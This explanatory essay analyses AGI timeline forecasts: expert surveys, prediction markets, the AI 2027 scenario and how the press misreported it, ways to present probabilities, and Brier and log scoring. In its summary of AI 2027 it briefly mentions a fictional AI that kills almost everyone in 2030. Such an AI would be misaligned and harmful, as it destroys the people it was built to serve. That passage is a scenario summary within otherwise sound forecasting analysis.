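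AI Impacts surveys only people who publish AI research. For its fourth survey it emailed 19,874 researchers who had published papers at six leading venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. It received 2,052 replies in December 2024 and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median date given for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. The researchers replied before METR published its first time horizon, and the results did not appear until September 2026, 21 months after the fieldwork.

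The median was 2061 in the 2016 survey, so the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18. The questions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) were nearly identical to the earlier ones, so changes in the questions can't explain much of this. Differences between respondents might, because each survey uses a new sample. Asterisk puts the overlap between the 2016 and 2022 respondents at about 6 percent. The median fell by five years in the 14 months before December 2024. If it kept falling at that pace, a survey this December would give about 2033, but that extrapolates from only two surveys.

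Forecasting sites attract whoever wants to take part. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects median predictions from Metaculus and from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. It shows these chances of AGI:

| AGI before | Chance |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 27% |
| 2030 | 49% |
| 2031 | 57% |
| 2035 | 68% |
| 2040 | 77% |
| 2045 | 83% |

The median is therefore early in 2030, and a straight line between the first two rows gives about 38 percent by the end of 2028. AI Digest still displayed these figures in late November 2026 but listed its last update as 26 June, so they may predate METR's report. The list also leaves out the definition of AGI, which matters on sites that host several versions.

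The most recent and smallest survey is by the news site Cybernews, which questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, and 19.4 percent expected it in three to five. Nearly half therefore dated it to 2028 or earlier, although 52.4 percent thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. The survey is weak evidence about AI researchers in general, because it had so few respondents and it is unclear how many people ignored the invitation. But it suggests that a late median date from 2024 may not describe researchers' views now.

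"Nearly half" is also a share of people, not a 50 percent probability. If 47 of 100 people are certain that AGI will exist by 2028 and the other 53 are certain that it won't, none of them thinks the chance is close to even.

### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of its questions, so each survey also tests how wording affects the answers. One version is about machines that can do every task, and another is about the automation of every occupation. Each date below is when the forecast chance reaches 50 percent.

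| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first row comes from Asterisk, the next two from Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the last from Portfolio, which gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 survey. The gap has narrowed, but the 56 years between 2042 and 2098 is still nearly four times the 15 years between the AI Futures date of 2027 and AI Impacts' 2042. Anyone who quotes 2042 as the view of AI researchers should also mention 2098.

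The order of the questions may have contributed. In the 2016 survey, the question about all occupations came after a list of particular ones, so respondents may still have been thinking of the hardest jobs. Scott Alexander offers a more general explanation in Asterisk. Many respondents build vision programs or robot arms and may never have thought about human-level AI in these terms, so they form an opinion on the spot, and small changes in wording can change it a lot.

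Forecasters give different answers when asked for a year than when asked for a probability. In 2016 AI Impacts asked some researchers when AI would have a 50 percent chance of managing a particular image-classification task, and their median answer was 2020. It asked others for the chance that AI would manage it by 2026, and they said 50 percent. The two groups' even-odds dates were therefore six years apart, on a forecast that reached only ten years ahead. Some of the second group may have answered 50 percent because they didn't know.

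The forecasting sites show a similar inconsistency. AI Digest lists a 27 percent chance of AGI before 2028 and, at the December 2028 point on its timeline, a 23 percent chance that "AGI achieves human-level cognitive tasks". The second probability is lower even though the event has a year longer to happen. Different people may have traded on the two questions, or the second may have stricter rules.

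LEAP asked its panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average answer for "rapid" was 23 percent, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that these are different quantities. A panellist who is sure that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" may think there is almost no chance that most of the panel will. The institute then changed its report to match the question.

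### Why the groups disagree

The panel's answers are months old, which explains some of the disagreement but probably not most of it. In summer 2025 and again nine months later, the institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate AI's likely impact. On Silver's ten-point scale, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Those are small changes for a period in which AI improved a great deal, so another six months seems unlikely to have moved the panel's AGI date from 2050 to 2028.

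The choice of respondents could bias survey results in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cautions that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field. But Portfolio reports that AI Impacts probably reached too few researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts recruits. Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited didn't reply. Grace and colleagues found that most groups had responded to the previous survey at similar rates. That reduces concern about bias by characteristics such as career stage or region, but it doesn't show whether people with strong views about AGI were more likely to answer than colleagues in the same group.

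People inside the companies expect much faster progress than people outside. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared Anthropic's staff with American adults:

| Statement | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my present work by 2030 | Over half | 5% (of workers) |
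| A task well suited to AI takes me a quarter of the time or less with it | 59% | 26% (of those who use AI at work) |

The last row concerns present experience, so part of the gap probably reflects what staff see every day. They work with better tools, and much of their work is code, which AI does well. But people who expect AI to advance quickly are also more likely to join Anthropic, and the comparison can't separate what they learned there from what they already believed. People with inside knowledge don't all expect early dates. Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, gives a probability about a third as high as that of Kokotajlo, an outsider, or a little more.

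His reason is that he reads the same evidence differently. Erdil doubts that AI can keep improving itself many times over with a fixed amount of computing power and data, and he considers the evidence for such a loop too weak for high confidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes the related point that Erdil and Lifland may agree on how fast benchmark scores will rise, because Erdil considers the scores weaker evidence about human-level AI. Interviews with researchers in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale. Participants broadly agreed on the stages by which AI would take over research, from coding help to complete research cycles, but differed widely on when this would happen.

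Forecasters' motives are harder to weigh. A company raising money can benefit from an early date, and Hassabis has said he chose some of his urgent language to get governments to act. Campaigners for a pause, including those at AI Futures, rely on the danger being near to make their case. Someone who thinks a pause would do harm has a reason to prefer later dates. These motives don't make an estimate wrong, but they give readers a reason to prefer forecasts with a method they can check, such as the AI Futures extrapolations, to dates that rest on a speaker's position.

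Forecasters also borrow from one another. On 17 November Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, wrote that Christiano's interview had added to the reasons he was shortening his own timeline, and that Christiano's words carried considerable weight. Deferring to a well-informed person can be sensible, but a reader who then counts both men has counted some of the same evidence twice. The AI Futures authors named METR's report as the biggest single influence on their change of mind, and Zvi Mowshowitz describes many others reconsidering in response to it. (He asks why it took a report by three METR staff to make people believe what the companies had already been saying.)

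A formula shows how much this can matter. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging them reduces error only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters would. With five forecasters and a correlation of 0.8, that is 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2. Five similar November forecasts could therefore be worth little more than one.

Ord instead argues in *Broad timelines* that when so many informed people disagree, nobody should be confident that their own side sees more clearly, so everyone should spread their probability widely. His interval of 3 to 100 years follows that advice and is compatible with nearly every forecast in the table of individuals. Anyone making a decision about 2028 in particular would also want his probability for that year.

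### Comparing two forecasts fairly

Kokotajlo expects automated AI research in 2027, and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. These dates are 13 years apart, but they refer to different events. To measure how far the two disagree, one has to compare their forecasts for the same event, with the same deadline and under the same condition.

A comparison of forecasts should start with the event each one predicts. Automating AI research and automating all work are different achievements, and subtracting a fixed number of years won't convert a forecast of one into a forecast of the other. Scott Alexander's estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* show how uncertain such a conversion can be. For the time between AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge jobs and AI that is obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90 percent of fields, he gives a 25 percent chance of under one year,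 a 50 percent chance of under four, and a 25 percent chance of ten or more. It is much better to ask both people about the same event, as Patel did when he asked about an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert.

Patel summarizes Erdil's forecast as around 20 percent before 2029. In the conversation itself, Erdil said 10 to 20 percent "over the next three years", which puts the deadline in late November 2029. If the risk is the same each month, that becomes 7 to 14 percent by the end of 2028. Patel's 20 percent is therefore slightly too high for that date, but it is close enough for the rest of the example.

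The condition is the easiest part to forget. Kokotajlo's warning about losing control applies unless the companies slow down substantially, while Erdil stated no condition. Suppose Kokotajlo's "over 50 percent" is 55, that he sees a 25 percent chance of a slowdown, and that he would then give the event only a 10 percent chance. His unconditional forecast is

0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 10% ≈ 44%.

If Erdil's 20 percent already allows for a slowdown, the two men are 24 points apart. If it assumes no slowdown, it should be compared with 55 percent, and they are 35 points apart. Patel reports that both men considered their disagreement modest and thought the risk high enough to require a serious plan.

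Averaging their original dates would have hidden all this. The midpoint of 2027 and 2040 is mid-2033, which neither of them forecast. Averaging the forecasts of groups has the same problem. The average of 2027 (AI Futures), 2030 (forecasting sites), 2042 (AI Impacts), 2047 (superforecasters) and 2050 (experts) is 2039. Adding AI Impacts' other answer, 2098, moves the average to 2049, even though it comes from the same survey as the 2042 date.

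Averaging forecasters' medians can mislead even when they are forecasting the same event. Suppose one forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2029, with a median of 2028, and another is sure that it will arrive between 2040 and 2060, with a median of 2050. The average of the medians is 2039, a year when both are sure it won't arrive. Averaging their probabilities instead gives a 50 percent chance by the end of 2029 and no further increase until 2040, which shows the disagreement. The same method applied to Kokotajlo's 55 percent and Erdil's 20 percent gives a chance of about 38 percent before 2029.

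## Presenting a forecast to the public

Most people learn of an AGI forecast from a title, a headline or a sentence someone else chose to quote, and never see the probability curve behind it. The scenario *AI 2027* reached far more people than its authors expected, and many of them remembered mainly the year.

### The year in the title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain. Its AI comes close to automating all coding in early 2027, and by that December it far outperforms the best people at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and its AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and builds AI that shares human goals.

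AI 2027's authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI. But when they published the scenario on 3 April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031, so neither thought AGI would probably exist by the end of 2027.

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview (Filan, 2026), Lifland explained this choice. He said 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they started writing in early 2024. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. At that stage, the team could easily have adjusted the story's figures for computing power, but moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. Lifland accepted the date because everyone on the team thought 2027 was the most likely year or close to it.

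The authors did disclose that their medians were later, but far more people see a title than read a footnote or listen to a whole interview. They explained in a front-page footnote, quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, that the story followed "something like our mode". *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo told the columnist Ross Douthat in an interview that his current guess was "more like 2028 instead of 2027".

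Lifland told Filan that *AI 2027* has two endings partly because a single ending might have made its authors look more confident than they were. But both endings follow the same events through most of 2027, so they show uncertainty about whether people survive but not about when the AI arrives. A branch in which coding automation stalled until 2030 would have shown that the date was uncertain too, and would have been closer to Lifland's own forecast.

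The response to AI 2027 was about as large as Lifland's 90th-percentile guess. He thinks the name was one reason people focused on timing more than the authors expected. He counts this partly as a success, because many people came to believe AGI could arrive soon. But others fixated on the exact year, or were annoyed to learn it wasn't the authors' median forecast.

### How a new median became a "delay"

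In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that AI was progressing somewhat more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario, and that he now said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". On 22 November the authors added a note to the scenario's foreword saying that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication, and that their medians had been somewhat later. At the end of December the group released a new forecasting model, and in January several newspapers reported that the group had pushed back its date for the end of the world.

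AI Futures Project collected the headlines. *The Guardian* had a leading expert delaying AI's "possible destruction of humanity". *Inc* had an expert who "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", although the deaths in the scenario come in 2030 and in only one of the two endings. The *Daily Mirror* offered to reveal "exactly how long is left". The group listed these errors:

- *The Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the authors had been confident of a milestone in 2027.
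- *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old most likely year with the new model's output at median settings. *The Washington Post* also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median.
- The same four papers presented the model's default output as Kokotajlo's view, when it used Lifland's settings.

The website labelled those settings as Lifland's, but Kokotajlo is better known, so journalists assumed they were his. The group has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default. It also accepts that the mistaken comparison was easy to make, because it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

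The size of the "delay" depends heavily on which numbers one compares:

| Comparison | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence: the story's date against the model output in *The Independent* | December 2027 | 2034 | Six to seven years |
| AGI: the most likely year, for the authors and then for Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | One or two years |
| AGI: Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 | About two and a half years |
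| AGI: Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 | About three and a half years |

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years. That figure happens to fall between the actual changes in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts, so the faulty comparison did little to distort it. But the same article gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, and a reader who compared that with the story's date would see a much larger revision than either forecaster had made to his AGI date.

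Implying that the authors had been certain probably did more damage, because someone who thinks an expert was sure of 2027 and is now sure of 2030 has good reason to stop listening. Kokotajlo had actually lowered his probability of AGI by the end of 2027 from somewhere under 50 percent to about 20 percent, an ordinary revision after nine months of slower progress than he expected.

Shorter versions of a story also tend to leave out uncertainty. The full article in The Independent correctly described 2027 as the most likely year and reported that Kokotajlo was still very uncertain. Its bullet-point summary omitted both points and said that the project had "initially predicted" that AI could develop superintelligence by 2027, and that this had now slipped. The article also used Kokotajlo's remark on X to explain the December model, but AI Futures Project dates the remark to November.

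eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) went wrong in its headline, because a new forecast doesn't buy anyone time. If AGI is going to arrive in 2029, it will do so whether forecasters expect it in 2027 or 2031. Slower progress than people had feared might mean there is more time left than they thought, but a later median could also just mean that the forecaster was wrong the first time.

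### Whether to name a year at all

In *Broad timelines*, Ord argues that forecasters who name a single year are more likely to see it pass without incident. The public may then dismiss both them and their wider community. He expects some of this in 2027, because many people heard about the scenario and many reporters treated it as a precise prediction.

Forecasters who name their most likely year run the greatest risk of looking wrong, because that year usually comes before their median. Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve, for example, peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. If he had put 2028 in a title, he would have had a nearly three-in-four chance of looking wrong once the year passed, even if every probability on the curve was right.

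A community of forecasters is in an even worse position. Suppose five people name 2027, 2028, 2029, 2031 and 2035. Unless AGI arrives in 2027, at least one forecaster's year will pass without it, and a critic can present that miss as everyone's. This gives cautious forecasters a reason to care how their bolder colleagues phrase their predictions.

*AI 2027* argues that vague claims can't be checked, and that "sticking our necks out with concrete predictions" lets people judge years later who was right. It cites a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, which got many things wrong but anticipated sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6 percent, but still gives Anthropic some credit for making predictions. It also says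 that clearer definitions and earlier checkpoints would have made those predictions better.

Specific predictions along the way make a scenario useful to check. *AI 2027* has many, including that AI would be speeding up software progress 1.5-fold by early 2026. People could check that prediction whatever the scenario was called. The year in the title adds only a crude hit-or-miss test, which well-calibrated 30 percent forecasts fail 70 percent of the time. So wanting checkable predictions is a good reason to write a detailed scenario, but not much of a reason to put a year in its title.

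Another defence of scenarios, which Lifland gave to Filan, is that they feel more real than abstract arguments and people are more likely to read them to the end. That is plausible, and the reaction to *AI 2027* supports it. But vivid detail can also make an event seem more likely than it is. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked one group of professional forecasters for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group for the chance of both such a break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's answers were more than three times as high, though a break accompanied by an invasion can't be more likely than a break with or without one.

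Readers of *AI 2027* could make the same mistake. Each detail makes the story as a whole less likely, and Lifland recalls that the authors gave the specific goals they chose for the AI perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of being right. Always choosing the most likely next event wouldn't have made the story probable either. A story written that way would leave out an extraordinary event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month, even though there is about a two-in-three chance that it happens at least once in three years. A detailed scenario can be a fair sample of what the future might be like, even though it is unlikely to happen as written.

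The remaining defence of the title "AI 2027" is urgency. Anyone who sees a substantial chance of AGI within two years has good reason to say so prominently, and a year in the title draws attention. Some critics who share the authors' worries thought the title would attract attention in 2025 but damage credibility in 2027. Kokotajlo has since said that one of the alternatives, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. Another response is that the exact year will hardly matter. If AI has visibly transformed the world by the end of 2027, few people will care that AGI is a year or two late, and if it hasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have helped much.

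That reply is fairly convincing about the choice between 2027 and 2029. Lifland and colleagues estimated this summer that events were moving at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, so the world of December 2027 may well look strange enough to protect the authors. But the reply does not help a forecaster whose chosen year passes without dramatic change. It also gives no reason to prefer a year alone to "a 20 percent chance by the end of 2027", which is also alarming.

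#### When a finer date matters

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people pay far too much attention to AI dates. In her view, the risk of catastrophe has for years been high and near enough to justify action, so most changes in a forecast shouldn't change what anyone does. She has seen people drop projects that might have been most useful in 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turned out to be worse. She thinks a precise date also leads audiences to quibble with the date instead of facing the evidence of danger.

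Her argument works well for plans that are worthwhile at almost any date. Suppose an emergency plan is worth making if the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 is above 5 percent. A forecaster's revision from 50 to 65 percent doesn't affect that decision. But suppose a research project costs $60,000 and produces $100,000 of value only if AGI arrives by then. The project is worth doing only if the chance is above 60 percent, so the same revision makes it worthwhile.

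Critics of Elmore's view add that careful forecasts have brought AGI to the attention of officials who would otherwise be dealing with other problems. Both sides could be right about different audiences. A voter deciding whether to support stricter AI rules probably doesn't need to know whether the median forecast is 2028 or 2031, but a student choosing between a two-year and a six-year course does need to know.

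Elmore and Ord both worry about how a date affects an audience, and some speakers choose their words for that effect. Hassabis has acknowledged doing this with some of his urgent language, according to Tom's Guide. Stressing a real risk isn't dishonest, but a listener who knows he does this can't tell how much of "it's soon" is his estimate and how much is encouragement to act. He could separate the two, for example by giving the probability he would bet on and then explaining why even a much lower one would justify preparing.

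### Experiments on uncertain forecasts

Speakers often leave out a forecast's uncertainty because they think audiences want a definite answer. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested whether people do want this in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, such as the result of a sports match, and made their own prediction. They then rated the advice or, in some studies, chose between two advisers.

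Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. When they had to choose, they were more likely to pick an adviser who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice. The researchers concluded that advisers gain from speaking confidently but not from claiming false certainty. On this evidence, people would trust an AI forecaster somewhat less for saying "I'm not sure, maybe 2028?" but probably not for saying "I put it at 50 percent by the end of 2028".

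The choice between words and numbers also affects a forecaster's credibility after an unlikely outcome occurs. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019) had people read a scientific prediction that an outcome was unlikely and then learn that it had occurred. Some saw the prediction in words, some as a number or a range, and some in words and numbers together. The forecaster lost the least credibility when the prediction was numerical, and it made no difference whether it was a single figure or a range.

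Giving a number instead of a word helps most when the forecast probability is low. If AGI arrives in 2027, people will probably judge a forecaster who said "20 percent" less harshly than one who said "unlikely". A number helps less when the forecast is 50 percent, because neither outcome would be a surprise. The closest evidence on Ord's worry, that a predicted event won't happen, is research on false alarms.

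LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night brought a large penalty. Participants saw a temperature forecast and a recommendation. Some of the recommendations to salt the roads were false alarms, and the researchers varied the rate of false alarms between groups.

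Both very high and very low rates of false alarm led to worse decisions. Reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice. Adding a probability to the forecast improved both compliance and the quality of decisions. If AI forecasts work the same way, moving a named year from 2027 to 2029 to avoid one embarrassment would help little, but replacing the year with a probability would help more.

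Probability words are too vague without numbers. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) describes a US intelligence report that called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post recommended Kent's work to the group and suggested using the same probability words more consistently.

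Even probability phrases with official definitions need the numbers printed beside them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines its phrases as numerical ranges. "Very likely", for example, means at least 90 percent. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested these phrases on members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*. People took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Printing the range next to each phrase brought their interpretations closer to the official definitions.

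These findings probably apply in part to AGI forecasts. The advantage of numbers over words lies in how people understand a sentence, so there is no obvious reason why it should disappear when the subject changes from climate to AI. The results on trust are less certain to apply. In the road-salting task, people soon learned whether it had frozen, and they could judge the advice over many nights. Anyone following a forecast of AGI by the end of 2028 must wait two years for a single result, and people may then disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

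Participants in a laboratory also have no prior loyalty to the forecaster, and the temperatures being forecast don't threaten their jobs. Someone who already thinks AI companies exaggerate may treat a missed date as proof that they do, however carefully the forecaster worded the forecast. Experimenters make sure that participants see the probability, whereas newspapers might cut it. The experiments therefore give good support for stating a probability, but little idea of how much trust a famous forecaster loses when the forecast year passes without human-level AI.

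Researchers could measure that loss directly before the first deadlines arrive. They could show a large sample of adults the same AGI forecast in different formats. In a follow-up, they could ask them to imagine that the deadline had passed without AGI and to say whether they would listen to the forecaster again. Imagined disappointment may be milder than real disappointment, but comparing the formats would still be informative.

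### What each format conveys

To compare the formats, suppose a forecaster assumes nobody deliberately slows development and gives minimal AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving by mid-2027, 20 percent by the end of 2027, 50 percent by the end of 2028, 65 percent by the end of 2030, 80 percent by the end of 2035 and 90 percent by the end of 2050. The figures are invented, but the shape of the distribution is typical. The likely misreadings are partly a matter of judgement, because the experiments above did not test all of these formats.

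| Format | Example | What it conveys | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | "AGI in 2028" | That the forecaster thinks AGI could be close | A promise, with no way to tell whether 2028 is the median, the most likely year or the earliest plausible one |
| Median with interval | "Even odds by the end of 2028, with an 80% interval from mid-2027 to 2050" | The middle and the width of the forecast | Fixed limits, although one time in five the date should fall outside them |
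| Several dates | "20% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2035" | How the chance grows, and that 20% remains after 2035 | Separate chances for separate periods, which people may try to add up |
| Cumulative curve | A line that rises from zero in December 2026 to 90% in 2050 | Every probability, including the chance between any two dates | A graph of AI becoming more capable |
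| Words with a number | "About as likely as not (50%) by the end of 2028" | A quick impression as well as an exact figure | The words alone, if an editor cuts the brackets |

Probabilities for several dates are probably the best default. A journalist who quotes only one of them still reports something true. Quoting only the interval, "between 2027 and 2050", would be inaccurate because it leaves out both the 50 percent and the possibility of later dates. Giving several dates also shows that the 50 percent doesn't just mean "I don't know". Three dates are enough for most readers, and the last should be far enough away to show the tail.

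Readers can misread "by" in this format. The 50 percent by the end of 2028 includes the 20 percent by the end of 2027, so the chance for 2028 alone is 30 percent. A phrase such as "rising to 50 percent by the end of 2028" makes this clear without having to explain cumulative probability.

A curve is better for specialists, who can compare it with other curves and score it later. A newspaper that prints one should label the vertical axis "chance that AGI exists by this date" and mark the point where the line crosses 50 percent. In conversation, even three probabilities may be too many. Ord has suggested telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. That sentence shows a range of dates and is short enough to repeat, though it gives no exact probability.

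A forecast's condition and the probability it gives to late dates are easy to lose in any format. Lifland and colleagues labelled their summer forecasts as conditional on progress "going as fast as is technically feasible". That is a stronger assumption than most people would guess, and without the label the forecasts would read as predictions of what will happen rather than of what would happen under one possible policy.

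Readers are less likely to dismiss the late dates in a forecast as a way to avoid being proved wrong if the forecaster gives reasons for them. In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains why he leaves some probability for dates after 2045. He says that he might be fundamentally wrong about everything and that some smart people expect AI to develop like a normal technology. He also thinks a shortage of computing power from about 2028 could slow progress more than he expects.

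### Three versions of one forecast

A reader who sees "50 percent chance of AGI by 2028" can't tell what AGI means, whether the deadline is the start or the end of the year, whether any conditions apply, what the other 50 percent covers, or when the forecast was made. The versions below use the invented forecast from the comparison of formats, with an assumed issue date of 4 December 2026.

The headline has the least room:

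> December 2026 forecast: 50% chance AI matches typical adults' thinking by end of 2028 without a slowdown, but it may take decades

That is long for a headline. If an editor needs to shorten it, the date of issue can move to the line below, since most news pages already show a date. The word "chance" and the phrase about decades should stay, because without them readers will expect the prediction to come true on time. "50%" is safer than "fifty-fifty".

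With two sentences, the forecaster can describe the event more clearly and put a number on the tail:

> "As of 4 December 2026, I think there's a 50 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to do the thinking tasks most adults can do, as long as nobody deliberately slows development. It could easily take longer, and I think there's about a 10 percent chance that it happens after 2050 or never."

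A journalist may use only one of those sentences. The first includes both the condition and the deadline so that it is accurate by itself. A journalist who quotes only the second has to explain what "it" means.

The full statement belongs on a page that the forecaster controls and can link to from everything else:

> This forecast, issued on 4 December 2026, is about when a developer will first finish a single AI system that can do the cognitive tasks most adults typically do, at least as well as the median adult. The system counts from the day its developer finishes it, even if nobody can buy it. I have published the test and the judges' names alongside this statement. If there is no deliberate slowdown, I put the chance at 20 percent by the end of 2027, 50 percent by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2028, 65 percent by the end of 2030, 80 percent by the end of 2035 and 90 percent by the end of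 2050. The other 10 percent covers later dates and the possibility that it never happens. A deliberate slowdown means a law, treaty or agreement between companies that halts the largest training runs for at least six months in total before the date in question. I think there is a 20 percent chance of one by the end of 2028. If it happens, I put the chance of the system by then at 10 percent. My overall forecast for the end of 2028, with or without a slowdown, is therefore 42 percent. I take the late dates seriously because AI may keep failing at long, untidy tasks, chips or electricity may run short, or my whole way of forecasting this may be wrong.

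The unconditional forecast is 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). If an editor cuts "without a slowdown" from the headline, the 50% figure becomes eight points too high, and readers can't tell. A forecaster who expects that cut could instead offer "42% chance by end of 2028, allowing for a slowdown". That number is less memorable than 50%, but it stays accurate even if the editor cuts "allowing for a slowdown".

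## Scoring a forecast before and after the deadline

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and another gives it 40 percent. A single result can't show whether either estimate was good, and it is only weak evidence about which was better. If AGI arrives by the deadline, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 50 to 40, or 1.25 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by 60 to 50, or 1.2 to 1.

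We learn more from a single outcome about a bold forecast than about a cautious one, and we can learn a lot from a long series of outcomes. In both cases, we need a rule for scoring a probability against what happened.

### Two ways to mark a probability

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

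Brier score = (p − o)².

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 either way. A 65 percent forecast scores 0.1225 if the event happens and 0.4225 if it doesn't.

The logarithmic score uses only the probability the forecaster gave to the result that occurred:

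log score = −log₂(probability given to what happened).

Lower is better here too, and each halving of that probability adds one point.

| Forecast of AGI | Brier, if it arrives | Brier, if it doesn't | Log, if it arrives | Log, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 3.32 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 65% | 0.1225 | 0.4225 | 0.62 | 1.51 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

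Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. Someone who believes 65 percent and says so has an expected Brier score of 0.65 × 0.1225 + 0.35 × 0.4225, or about 0.23. If they exaggerate and say 100 percent, their expected score is 0.35, which is worse. Without the squaring, the exaggerated forecast would have the better expected score, 0.35 compared with 0.455 for the honest one.

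The Brier and log scores treat extreme forecasts differently. If AGI arrived by 2028, someone who had given it a 1 percent chance and someone who had given it 0.1 percent would both get Brier scores close to 1, though the first thought it ten times as likely. Their log scores would be 6.6 and 10. The log score therefore distinguishes better between sceptics, but a single forecast of 0 percent for an event that then happens makes a forecaster's average permanently infinite.

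### Why arrival would count for more

Legg gave minimal AGI a 65 percent chance before 2028. Suppose a sceptic gives it 10 percent. If minimal AGI arrives by then, Legg will have given the outcome 6.5 times the probability the sceptic did. If it doesn't, the sceptic will have given the outcome 90 percent and Legg 35, a ratio of about 2.6 to 1 in the sceptic's favour. These likelihood ratios can also be calculated from the difference in log scores. If minimal AGI arrives, the sceptic scores 3.32 and Legg 0.62, a difference of 2.7, and 2 to the power of 2.7 is 6.5.

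The sceptic would lose more trust if minimal AGI arrived than Legg would if it didn't, because the sceptic made the more confident forecast. An observer who starts with equal trust in both should put the chance of arrival at 37.5 percent, halfway between the two forecasts. Arrival would surprise this observer more than non-arrival, so it should change their mind more. Their trust in Legg's forecast would rise from 50 percent to 87 percent if minimal AGI arrived, and fall to 28 percent if it didn't. The rise and the fall must cancel out when weighted by how likely the observer thought each result was, because an observer who expected the result to raise their trust in Legg should already trust him more.

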